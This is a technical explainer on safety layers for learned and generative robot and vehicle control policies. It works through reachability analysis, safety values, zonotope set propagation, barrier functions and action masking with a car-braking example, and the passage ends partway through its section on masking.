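# Reachability analysis and action masking as safety layers for generative control policies

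## Control under constraints, learned policies and the safety layer

A control policy is a rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next, such as how far a car turns its wheels or how much thrust a drone gives each rotor. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand, but many now train neural networks on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. Training makes good actions likely but does not rule out bad ones, and a single bad action in a vehicle or an aircraft may cause a crash. A safety layer is a separate component between the policy and the motors that stops, corrects or replaces actions that would break a stated constraint. It must account for the consequences of an action beyond the next instant. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes the situations from which the machine can still avoid violations indefinitely, and the actions that allow it to do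 so. Much of the recent work concerns generative policies, which sample their actions from a learned distribution using the techniques behind image generators.

### A car and a wall

For a car driving straight towards a wall, the state s consists of the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v. The action a is the car's acceleration for the next tenth of a second, from −5 metres per second squared (full braking) to +3. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Basic physics gives this rule for the car, but nobody can write it down exactly for a legged robot on gravel. The policy takes a state and returns either an action or a probability distribution from which the controller draws an action.

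At every step the car earns a reward r, say one point per metre of progress, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Most methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead keeps about 37 percent of its weight. A reward critic is a network that estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for a given state and action. *VINE* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train one. For a recorded step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, training moves the estimate for (s, a) towards r plus γ times the estimate for s′ and the action that the policy would choose there.

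The car must stay at least one metre from the wall, so let h(s) = 1 − d, which is positive exactly when the car is too close. The cost is c(s) = max(h(s), 0), which equals h(s) when the car is too close and zero otherwise. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this convention. Many tasks instead assign a cost of 1 to each step that violates the constraint.

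### Hard constraints and cost budgets

The standard framework for learning under constraints is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward, starting distribution and discount, plus one or more cost functions, each with a threshold b, or cost budget. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes expected discounted reward while keeping each expected discounted cost at or below its budget.

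A hard constraint is stricter than a limit on expected cost, which applies only to the average over episodes. It requires h(s) ≤ 0 at every step of every episode, where an episode is one run from start to finish. Here are invented costs for two policies over five episodes, with a cost of 1 for each step inside the one-metre margin and a budget of 10.

| Episode | Cost, policy A | Cost, policy B |
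|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 45 | 9 |
| Mean | 9 | 9 |

Policies A and B both meet the budget, and both break the hard constraint. B slightly enters the margin on every run, while A completes four runs without a violation and then spends four and a half seconds up against the wall. The budget does not distinguish between these two patterns. Better training does not remove the problem, because even the optimal solution of the budgeted problem can contain individual runs that violate the constraint, as *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out.

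Setting the budget for average cost to zero forces zero cost in practically every episode, because cost is never negative. But a learned estimate of total future cost is hardly ever exactly zero, and Zheng and colleagues found that the test then rejects large numbers of safe states. A budget makes sense for harms that add up and trade off, such as wear on a gearbox, but is poorly suited to collisions.

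### How generative policies turn noise into actions

When there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, half of the recorded drivers might steer left (−1) and half right (+1). A policy trained by regression to minimise the squared distance to the recorded actions learns to output 0, which drives the car into the obstacle. It learns this because 0 has a squared error of 1 every time, while steering to either side has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. A Gaussian policy, which outputs a mean and a spread, does little better. Its best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its most likely action is still straight ahead.

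Diffusion policies avoid the average by building the action up in stages. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for robots that act on camera images. In training, one adds noise of a randomly chosen strength to a recorded action and trains a network to predict the noise from the noisy action, the noise strength and the robot's observation. To act, the controller starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until a clean action remains. On their real robots, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but sampled in 10 steps, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

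A generative control policy usually outputs a short sequence of future actions, often called an action chunk. The robot executes the first part of the sequence, then plans again from new observations. Sampling actions as a sequence helps the robot follow one plan consistently. If the policy sampled each action separately, a car could jerk left, then right, then left again.

Flow matching also turns noise into actions, but by a slightly different method. Let z be a noise sample, let a be a recorded action, and let t be time, running from 0 to 1. The point x = t·a + (1 − t)·z moves in a straight line from noise to action with velocity a − z. A network v(x, t, s) learns to predict that velocity from the point, the time and the state s. At run time the controller starts from a new noise sample and takes K steps, adding v/K each time. Yang and colleagues use ten steps, and note that a diffusion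 model can also be written as a velocity field under suitable parameterisations.

Sampling takes several steps because a single big step would give the same answer as regression. At t = 0 the sample is pure noise and carries no information about left or right, so the best prediction of the final action is the average, 0, and one big step would land there. With small steps, the network recomputes the velocity at each new sample. A sample slightly to the right fits +1 better than −1, so the next velocity moves it further right. In the limit of tiny steps and a perfectly trained network, every positive draw of noise ends at +1 and every negative draw at −1.

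Researchers dispute how much of this happens in practice. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared flow policies with regression policies of identical architecture on 28 common imitation benchmarks and found that flow policies had an advantage of more than 5 percent on only a handful of tasks. They found only single clusters of actions in states chosen to be ambiguous, including states in the T-shaped block-pushing task that Chi and colleagues had used to show left-or-right behaviour. Executing the average of 64 sampled actions lowered success only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on the block task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a precise tool-hanging task. Pan and colleagues credit the flow policies' gains to step-by-step computation combined with noise during training.

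That result weakens the usual explanation of imitation, but it does not carry over directly to constrained control. A constraint can split the good actions into separate regions with unsafe actions between them, and Li and colleagues argue that a distribution with a single peak cannot cover two such regions without also assigning probability to the unsafe actions between them. Their trained diffusion policy for a planar quadrotor can pass an obstacle on either side from almost the same starting point. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion model in their method with a Gaussian, violations rose on all six tasks they tried, including a fivefold increase on one. The replacement changes both the shape of the distribution and the step-by-step computation, so the comparison does not show which of the two matters.

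### Harmless now, unavoidable later

In the wall example, the car is 42 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Full braking takes v²/(2·5) = 40 metres, so a car that brakes now stops 2 metres from the wall, outside the margin. If the policy instead holds its speed for another tenth of a second, the car rolls 2 metres. At 40 metres from the wall, h equals −39, so any check of the present state passes easily. But the car still needs 40 metres to stop and has only 39 before the margin begins, so no later action can keep it out of the margin.

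Actions that violate no constraint now can still steer a system into states where failure is inevitable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A useful definition of a safe action therefore has to account for future states. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to satisfies the constraint and itself offers a safe action, and so on to the end of the episode. Reachability analysis summarises this condition in one number per state, the safety value, which is the largest value h will reach in the future under the best available behaviour.

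### Where the safety layer sits

The safety layer checks the action the policy proposes, and the machine executes the result. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish layers by when they intervene. Some project or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it, while masking restricts the choice beforehand. They call a layer "provably safe" only if it relies on a model of the dynamics that covers everything the real system can do. Without such a model, a layer can still help, but its guarantee becomes probabilistic or disappears.

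Training a policy only on safe demonstrations does not guarantee that it will obey safety limits, so it does not replace the safety layer. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) tested this on π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, by setting position limits at the extremes of the training data, so that every demonstration obeyed them. After fine-tuning on those demonstrations, the policy respected the limits in familiar simulated scenes in 84 percent of steps when lifting a pot, but in only 20 percent when placing a shoe. Because the limits were so tight, even a small overshoot counted as a violation, so these figures are weak evidence of danger.

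Safe examples often do not exist. In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) describe a robot arm that must open a drawer with a wine glass left beside it. No demonstration contained the glass, and retraining for each new object is impractical, so something has to enforce the constraint while the robot runs.

Each correction by the safety layer moves the machine away from the demonstrated behavior. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on policies that act on images and written instructions, warns that corrections can drive a robot into states with little training data. The policy may then propose a worse action than the one the layer rejected.

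### Offline and online learning

Policies and critics learn from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. In online learning, the policy acts during training and adds its own experience to the record. It can discover its mistakes by trying them, but outside a simulator those mistakes happen on the real system. In offline learning, the record is fixed, and as Zheng and colleagues stress, only the finished policy has to be safe.

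Offline training gives no direct evidence about behaviour missing from the data. If no recorded driver braked late at 42 metres, the critic must extrapolate the value of doing so, and a policy that searches for high values will tend to choose actions the critic overestimates. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which adds a third objective to reward and safety, and the three can conflict.

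### The two benchmarks and their scores

Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks mainly for online learning. Simple robots (a point, a car, a four-legged "doggo", an ant) go to goals, push boxes or press buttons, and incur cost for entering hazard zones, touching pillars or knocking into vases. In the velocity tasks, running faster earns more reward, but exceeding a speed limit incurs cost.

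*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the usual test for offline learning. DSRL is built from more than 75,000 recorded episodes on 38 tasks, and the recordings deliberately mix safe and unsafe behaviour. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the driving simulator MetaDrive, and Bullet-Safety-Gym, which is similar to Safety-Gymnasium but has shorter episodes.

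Both benchmarks report two normalised numbers. In DSRL, normalised reward is (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R is the policy's total reward per episode and the other two are the lowest and highest totals on record for the task. It can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Normalised cost is the average total cost per episode divided by the budget, and a policy counts as safe when the result is below 1. The reference points differ between papers:

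| Source | Normalised reward of 1 | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | reward of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost | 25 |
| Liu and colleagues | highest recorded total for the task | 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere, averaged |
| Zheng and colleagues | highest recorded total for the task | 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 5 elsewhere |

Scores from different papers are comparable only when the budgets match. For example, a policy with an average cost of 15 on a Safety-Gymnasium task scores a comfortably safe 0.44 under the budgets in the second row, but 1.5 under those in the third.

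The scores also show how much reward is lost when policies are made safer. On the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues report that a version of PPO with a penalty on cost cut the cost by 98 percent and lost 45 percent of the reward. On a button-pressing task with the car, the same method stayed under the cost budget but had a normalised reward of 0.01, which means it had almost stopped pressing buttons. In the offline setting, Liu and colleagues trained one imitator on all the recordings and another on only the safe ones. Averaged over the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the first scored 0.46 in reward and 3.03 in cost, and the second scored 0.34 and 0.75.

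Neither number measures whether a policy satisfies a hard constraint. Evaluations commonly run 20 episodes per trained policy. With a budget of 10, a policy passes if nineteen episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 190, because the average is 9.5. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) states that its DSRL results concern average cost, not constraint satisfaction in every state. The same caution applies to methods designed for zero violations. On the car's button task, Zheng and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.26, far better than any rival in their comparison, but with a budget of 10 that is still an average cost of 2.6 per episode.

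## Reachable sets and the states from which safety can be kept

Suppose the car is now 15 metres from the wall and approaching it at 10 metres per second. Every half second the controller picks an acceleration a between −5 and 5 metres per second squared. To keep the arithmetic simple, let h(s) = −d, without the one-metre margin, so the car may stop against the wall but go no further. The car cannot reverse, and once it brakes to a stop, it stays there. Reachability analysis determines whether the car can still avoid a collision by computing with sets of states instead of single predicted paths.

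### Forward and backward reachable sets

The forward reachable set after k steps contains every state the system could be in k steps from now, given its starting state and the actions it could take. After one half-second step at acceleration a, the car is 10 − 0.125a metres from the wall and moving at 10 + 0.5a metres per second. The forward reachable set after one step is therefore a line segment, from 10.625 metres at 7.5 metres per second (full braking) to 9.375 metres at 12.5 metres per second (full acceleration). No state on that segment violates the constraint. After three steps the set includes states beyond the wall, but the car can reach them only if it accelerates towards the wall, so they do not mean that the car is unsafe.

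A backward reachable set contains the states that lead to a chosen target set, which in safety analysis is the set of failures. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) developed the standard method for computing these sets in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. In their example, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within five nautical miles of each other. The states that lead to a conflict extend many miles in front of an aircraft but not far behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards.

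For safety, "lead to" has to mean that the controller cannot prevent the failure, whatever it does. The car could be driven into the wall from almost any state, so a safety layer that ruled out every state from which a crash is possible would never let it move. The definition must also cover the whole period, not just its last instant. Otherwise an aircraft that flew into another's protected zone and out of the far side before time ran out would count as having avoided it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use "backward reachable set" only for the states that end in the target at exactly a given time, and "backward reachable tube" for the states that reach it at any moment up to that time. Mitchell and colleagues compute the tube, although they call it a set.

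With an unlimited time horizon, the tube contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. All other states form the feasible region, from which some policy can keep h at or below zero at every future step. The car satisfies the constraint now if d ≥ 0, but it is in the feasible region only if d ≥ v²/10, the distance it needs to stop under full braking. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) call the states that satisfy the constraint the "constraint set" and the feasible region the "safe set". They define the safe set as the largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. A set is controlled invariant if some controller can keep the system in it forever once the system starts there.

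### The safety value and its recursion

A policy π that starts in s produces a sequence of states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on. It never violates the constraint exactly when every h(s_t) is at most zero, which is the same as saying that the largest of them is at most zero. Some policy can manage this exactly when the best policy can. This gives the safety value:

V_h(s) = min over π of max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t)

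The feasible region is then {s : V_h(s) ≤ 0}, provided that some policy attains the minimum. For the car, the best policy is full braking. Under this policy, h = −d rises until the car stops after v²/10 metres, so V_h(s) = v²/10 − d. When d is 15 metres and v is 10 metres per second, V_h(s) = 10 − 15 = −5. This state is feasible because the car can stop in 10 metres, with 5 metres to spare.

The value −5 is a distance in metres only because h is a distance in metres. Rescaling h would change the number but not its sign, and only the sign decides whether a state is feasible. The sign convention varies between papers. In the work of Mitchell, Bansal and Fisac, high values are safe and the controller maximises a minimum. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses an h that is never negative, so a feasible state has a value of exactly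 zero and the value no longer shows the 5-metre margin.

Nobody can simulate every policy forever, but the maximum splits into a part about now and a part about later. The largest of h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂) and so on is the larger of h(s₀) and the largest of the rest. The controller can no longer change h(s₀), so its choice of action matters only through the next state s′. Hence:

Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

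V_h(s) = min over a of Q_h(s, a)

The safe action set in a feasible state is {a : Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0}. For the car, substituting the next distance and speed gives Q_h = (10 + 0.5a)²/10 − (10 − 0.125a), which simplifies to a·(1.125 + 0.025a). The factor in parentheses is positive for every acceleration the car can produce, so Q_h has the same sign as a, and the safe actions are exactly those with a ≤ 0.

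| Acceleration | Speed after 0.5 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Q_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 7.5 | 10.625 | 5.625 | −5 |
| −2 | 9 | 10.25 | 8.1 | −2.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.875 | 11.025 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 9.375 | 15.625 | 6.25 |

Holding the speed is safe, but it uses up all the spare distance. The car is then 10 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and the only safe action left is full braking. Full acceleration leaves the car more than 9 metres from the wall after half a second, but even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall 0.9 seconds later at almost 8 metres per second.

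The recursion can also be used to compute V_h, by starting with V = h and applying it repeatedly. After k rounds, V is the best achievable worst case over the next k steps. For the car at 9.375 metres and 12.5 metres per second, the successive values are −9.375, −3.75, 0.625, 3.75, 5.625 and 6.25, and then they stay constant. The value first becomes positive, indicating a violation, in the second round. A safety layer that checked only the proposed half second and one further step of braking would therefore approve the full acceleration.

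Starting from V = h matters because the recursion also has false solutions. Any constant at least as large as the highest value of h satisfies it, and a positive constant would mark every state as unsafe. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) removed this ambiguity by adding a discount factor γ. Ganai and colleagues write the discounted recursion as V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}. For γ below 1, it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to that solution from any starting point. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, which makes it possible to learn V_h from data.

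### Why safe actions keep the system safe

If the system starts in the feasible region and the machine always executes an action from the safe action set, the system never violates the constraint. The proof is by induction on the time step t.

At t = 0, V_h(s₀) ≤ 0 by assumption. If V_h(s_t) ≤ 0 at some step t, then at least one action has Q_h(s_t, a) ≤ 0, because V_h(s_t) is the minimum of Q_h(s_t, a) over all actions. The safe action set is therefore not empty. For any action in this set, the definition of Q_h implies that the larger of h(s_t) and V_h(s_{t+1}) is at most zero, so both are at most zero. Since h(s_t) ≤ 0, there is no violation at step t. Since V_h(s_{t+1}) ≤ 0, the next state is in the feasible region, and the same argument applies there.

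The argument holds for every safe action, so a generative policy may sample any action in the set. The set is also as large as it can be. Because h is not positive in a feasible state, any action there with Q_h > 0 leads to a state with V_h > 0, from which no policy can avoid a violation.

The guarantee holds only if the dynamics are correct, the start is feasible and the values are exact. If the car's brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, a car that holds its speed for half a second, as the table permits, then needs 12.5 metres to stop but has only 10. It hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. If the start is infeasible, the safe action set is empty and the theorem does not apply. In practice the layer also needs fresh state estimates and must meet control deadlines. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists both among the requirements for a working safety filter.

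The values need not be exact, but it is not enough for every error to be on the cautious side. Suppose a safety layer also excludes every state with a speed between 7 and 8 metres per second. The car at 10 metres and 10 metres per second has one safe action, full braking, which slows it to 7.5 metres per second. The layer would then approve the car's current state but reject every action available in it. Krasowski and colleagues prevent this by requiring every next state to offer a safe action too. A safety layer can therefore use a region smaller than the feasible region, as long as the smaller region is controlled invariant.

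### Disturbances as an opponent's moves

Real brakes do not deliver exactly what the controller asks for. Reachability analysis usually handles this by adding a disturbance w with known limits and treating it as the move of an opponent who wants the system to fail. The recursion gains one maximum:

V_h(s) = max{h(s), min over a of max over w of V_h(s′)}

An action is safe if the next state is feasible for every w within the limits, and the same induction applies as before. Because of the order of the minimum and the maximum, the opponent picks w knowing a, but it does not know the controller's future actions. The guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen action, so, as Bansal and colleagues point out, this does not assume that wind or friction reacts to the controller.

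Suppose the car's actual acceleration is a + w, with w anywhere between −1 and 1. In the worst case, full braking delivers only 4 metres per second squared, and V_h becomes v²/8 − d. The car at 15 metres is still feasible, with a value of −2.5, but its safe actions shrink from a ≤ 0 to about a ≤ −2.9, because w can weaken both the present action and all the later braking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this treatment may be too pessimistic for quantities that hardly change, since it lets them vary abruptly from moment to moment. Brake wear, for example, barely changes during a single stop. Such worst-case assumptions also reduce reward.

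The limits on w must therefore be wide enough for the guarantee to hold, but widening them shrinks the feasible region. Fisac and colleagues estimated the limits from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty at each state. They tested this on a small quadrotor learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan that was absent from the model's data, the quadrotor could hit the ground even under a safety policy designed for disturbances. With an added check that compared the observed motion with the model's predictions, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and moved away from the fan's airflow.

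They also proved that it is enough for the limits to hold along one contour of the safety value on the safe side, if the controller applies the safest action there. The system moves continuously, so it cannot leave the enclosed region without crossing that contour.

If a disturbance such as noise can occasionally be arbitrarily large, almost every state carries some chance of failure, and the worst case is always a violation. For such systems, Ganai and colleagues describe replacing the worst-case value with the lowest achievable probability of ever violating the constraint. This probability obeys a similar recursion, but uses an indicator that is 1 in violating states instead of h, and averages over next states instead of taking the worst case. Other road users pose a related problem, since no driver can rule out a collision with someone determined to cause one. Krasowski and colleagues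 report that practitioners often weaken the specification to "legal safety", under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count against the controller.

### Hamilton-Jacobi equations on a grid

If the time step shrinks towards zero, the recursion becomes a differential equation. Let f(s, a) be the rate at which the state changes and let ∇V_h be the gradient of the safety value, meaning its slope in each state dimension. Over a very short time, action a changes the value at a rate of ∇V_h · f(s, a). Once the horizon is long enough for V_h to stop changing, it satisfies:

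0 = max{h(s) − V_h(s), min over a of ∇V_h(s) · f(s, a)}

Either the worst moment is now, so that V_h = h, or the best action just keeps the safety value from rising. The car's V_h = v²/10 − d satisfies this condition. The distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate a, so the value changes at rate v·(1 + a/5). The lowest possible rate is exactly zero, at a = −5, while h − V_h = −v²/10 is never positive. The condition is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and adding an opponent's maximum over w makes it a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. V_h can have kinks where it has no gradient, so the theory uses a generalised solution, called the viscosity solution, to identify the right function.

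Mitchell and colleagues solved the equation numerically on a grid of states, working backwards in time from the set of failures. Their test case was a pursuit between two aircraft that fly at fixed speeds and can only turn. Only the relative position and heading matter, so the state has three dimensions, and there is an exact solution to compare against. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average error was under 3 percent of a cell. They then applied the method to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre at Oakland, California. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

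The error can have either sign, so a state just inside the computed boundary may be unsafe. The numerical method does not guarantee an over-approximation of the unsafe states, so a margin around the boundary is a sensible precaution.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found a subtler flaw in the theorem that links the equation's solution to the unsafe set. For example, a vehicle might move forward at constant speed towards a single point it must not touch, with sideways velocity a + w, where the controller chooses a and the opponent chooses w. If w can be anything between −1 and 1, the opponent can cancel every a, and a collision is unavoidable. If w can only be −1 or 1, the opponent cannot cancel a = 0, so the vehicle drifts to one side and the controller can then keep it there. The equation has the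 same solution in both cases, so the 2005 theorem wrongly implies that the collision is unavoidable in both. The theorem also needs the velocities the opponent can produce to form a convex set, one without gaps or dents. The flaw affects only states whose value is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues say practitioners need not worry about it.

Grid size is a much bigger obstacle. With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two-dimensional state needs 10,000 values. A six-dimensional state needs a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A quadrotor with position, orientation and their rates of change has twelve dimensions and would need 10²⁴ values. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three dimensions interactively, and four or five slowly. In 2024 Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six.

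When the dynamics have suitable structure, a system can be split into smaller coupled parts without losing exactness. Bansal and colleagues describe this method, which made the computation feasible for a ten-dimensional model of a hovering quadrotor. Faster hardware allows the computation to run during operation, as with the onboard graphics-processor solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), but the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

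### Propagating sets with zonotopes

A safety layer can check a proposed action without computing the value of every state. Starting from the present state, it computes all the states that could result from taking the action and then following a fallback plan, such as full braking, under any permitted disturbance. If the whole set avoids failures and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill, the action is safe. One fallback plan that passes this check is enough, even if it isn't the best one.

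The computed set must contain every state the real system could reach. Such an over-approximation is sound because if the computed set avoids the wall, so does the car. But a loose over-approximation can reach the wall even when the car cannot, which causes the layer to reject safe actions.

Zonotopes are convenient for this work because the two operations that matter, linear maps and addition, are exact and need no grid. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point reached by adding to c each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) gives both operations. A linear map applies to the centre and to each generator separately. The sum of two zonotopes contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, and is computed by adding the centres and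 joining the lists of generators.

Suppose the car's sensors report a distance of 15 metres, give or take 0.2, and a speed of 10 metres per second, give or take 0.1. The starting zonotope has centre (15, 10) and generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). The policy proposes a = −4, and w again lies between −1 and 1 and stays constant during the step. The dynamics move each state (d, v) to (d − 0.5v, v) and then add (−0.125, 0.5) times the actual acceleration.

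- The centre moves to (10, 10), and the commanded braking shifts it to (10.5, 8).
- The distance error stays (0.2, 0), while the speed error becomes (−0.05, 0.1), because a faster car also gets closer to the wall.
- The disturbance contributes a third generator, (−0.125, 0.5).

Adding up the sizes of the generators gives a distance of 10.5 ± 0.375 metres and a speed of 8 ± 0.6 metres per second. The worst point combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, 10.125 metres at 8.6 metres per second. Braking at the guaranteed 4 metres per second squared from there takes 9.2 metres, so the layer approves the action. For a = −3, the worst point is 10 metres at 9.1 metres per second, and stopping would take about 10.4 metres. The layer has to reject that action, even though it would be safe with perfect sensors.

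One step of this kind takes little more than a matrix multiplication, so the computation stays manageable as the number of dimensions grows. Nonlinear dynamics are harder to handle. They are usually approximated by a linear map, with another set added that is large enough to contain the approximation error. The sets then grow with every step, and over long predictions they can become too large to verify any action as safe. As with the grid, soundness depends on the model, although Krasowski and colleagues allow a simplified model if it still covers the real system's behaviour.

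### Neural approximation

A neural network can represent V_h without storing a value for every grid point. Training adjusts the network until its output approximately satisfies the differential equation or the recursion on sampled states. In 2017 Bansal and colleagues could cite only results in two and three dimensions, where networks took less memory than grids. In 2019 Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. The survey by Ganai and colleagues includes a 17-dimensional model of an F-16 fighter that must avoid the ground, and a study with a 112-dimensional state that includes laser scanner readings.

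A value function learned by a neural network does not carry a safety guarantee. The network can overestimate or underestimate the true value by an unknown amount, and where that value is near zero, a small error can cause an unsafe action to be approved. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that repeated value updates converge to the solution of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks. That result supports the training target, but it does not bound the error of a particular trained network. A learned value may be the only one available for a robot with dozens of state dimensions and no reliable model, but there is little reason to use one when the system is small enough to solve on a grid.

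### Barrier functions and cumulative cost

A control barrier function is another way to certify a safe region. It is a function b(s) that is at least zero in the region, and *Physical AI* describes it as limiting how quickly the system approaches unsafe states. Usually, b must not fall faster than α·b, for some positive constant α, so the system must approach more slowly as it nears the boundary, where b is zero and may not fall at all.

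The function b = d − v²/10, which is −V_h, is a barrier function for the car. The distance d to the wall is not, because its rate of change is −v, which the controller cannot alter instantly. By the time the condition fails for d, no acceleration can restore it. For the car at 15 metres, b is 5, and the condition on b becomes a ≤ −5 + 2.5α. With α = 1 per second, the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. With α = 2, the limit is a ≤ 0, the same as the safe action set for half-second steps, because b may then shrink at a rate that would bring it to zero in exactly half a second.

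So the safety value can serve as a barrier function, but a barrier function need not describe the whole feasible region. A designer who counts on braking at only 3 metres per second squared could use b = d − v²/6, which is also valid because the car can brake harder than that. But at a distance of 15 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, b is negative, so the region it certifies leaves out a state from which the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. Finding a valid function is often easier than finding the largest region, and the two approaches serve the same purpose. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) places them in a common framework, and *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) covers both alongside methods that predict ahead with a fallback plan.

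Expected cumulative cost, the quantity that cost budgets limit, differs from the safety value because it adds up costs over time. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the objective in safety problems is instead a minimum or maximum over time. For example, twenty steps with a violation of 0.1 each have the same undiscounted total as a single step with a violation of 2, but the maximum violation is 0.1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

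The usual cost is zero until a violation begins, so the best achievable cumulative cost is zero everywhere inside the feasible region. It is zero for the car at both 15 metres and 100 metres, while the safety values are −5 and −90. An estimate of cumulative cost therefore does not show when the car is nearing the edge of the region. A different running cost can make the sum carry this information. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* constructs one whose total is negative exactly in the states of the backward reachable tube.

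## Masking, projecting and replacing unsafe actions

Even when the safe action set is known, the machine needs a rule for what to do when the policy proposes an action outside it. The car 15 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, can safely choose any acceleration from −5 to 0, but its policy may propose +3.

Action masking removes unsafe actions from the policy's distribution before the controller samples an action. If π(a|s) is the probability (or density) that the policy gives to action a in state s, the masked policy gives safe actions π(a|s)/Z(s) and unsafe ones zero. Z(s) is the total probability of the safe actions under the original policy, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

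With action projection, the controller samples an action from the original policy and, if it is unsafe, moves it to the nearest safe action. For the car, +3 becomes 0. Action replacement also starts by sampling, but swaps an unsafe action for a prepared safe one, such as full braking, that need not resemble it. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a version that picks the substitute at random from the safe action set.

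Early in training, a policy might draw uniformly from −5 to 5, so half of its proposals are unsafe. Masking turns this into a uniform distribution from −5 to 0. Projection moves the unsafe half of the probability to 0 and leaves the other half spread evenly from −5 to 0. Replacement with full braking moves the unsafe half to −5 instead. Random replacement gives the same result as masking here, but only because the proposal is uniform.

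All these interventions move the same amount of probability and differ only in where they move it. Total variation distance measures this amount as the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids* (2026) proves that for a discrete mask, the distance between the original and masked distributions equals the original probability of the excluded actions, which for the car is one half. The same holds for projection and replacement, because neither makes any safe action less likely.

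Projection changes the car's unsafe proposals to 0, and holding the speed for half a second uses up all the spare distance, leaving none for the next step. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row likewise left projection with a very small set of safe actions. They report that Fisac and colleagues prefer to replace an unsafe action with the one that steers furthest from failure, arguing that this performs better in uncertain real environments. Replacement preserves the spare distance, but the car then brakes fully even when the proposal was only slightly unsafe.

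### From discrete to continuous masks

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, masking requires one safety check per action and a division to make the remaining probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the car can choose −5, −2, 0, 1 or 5, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If only the first three are safe, their total probability is 0.4, so the masked probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0. Algorithms that learn action values must also apply the mask when computing training targets, or they will count reward from future actions that the mask forbids.

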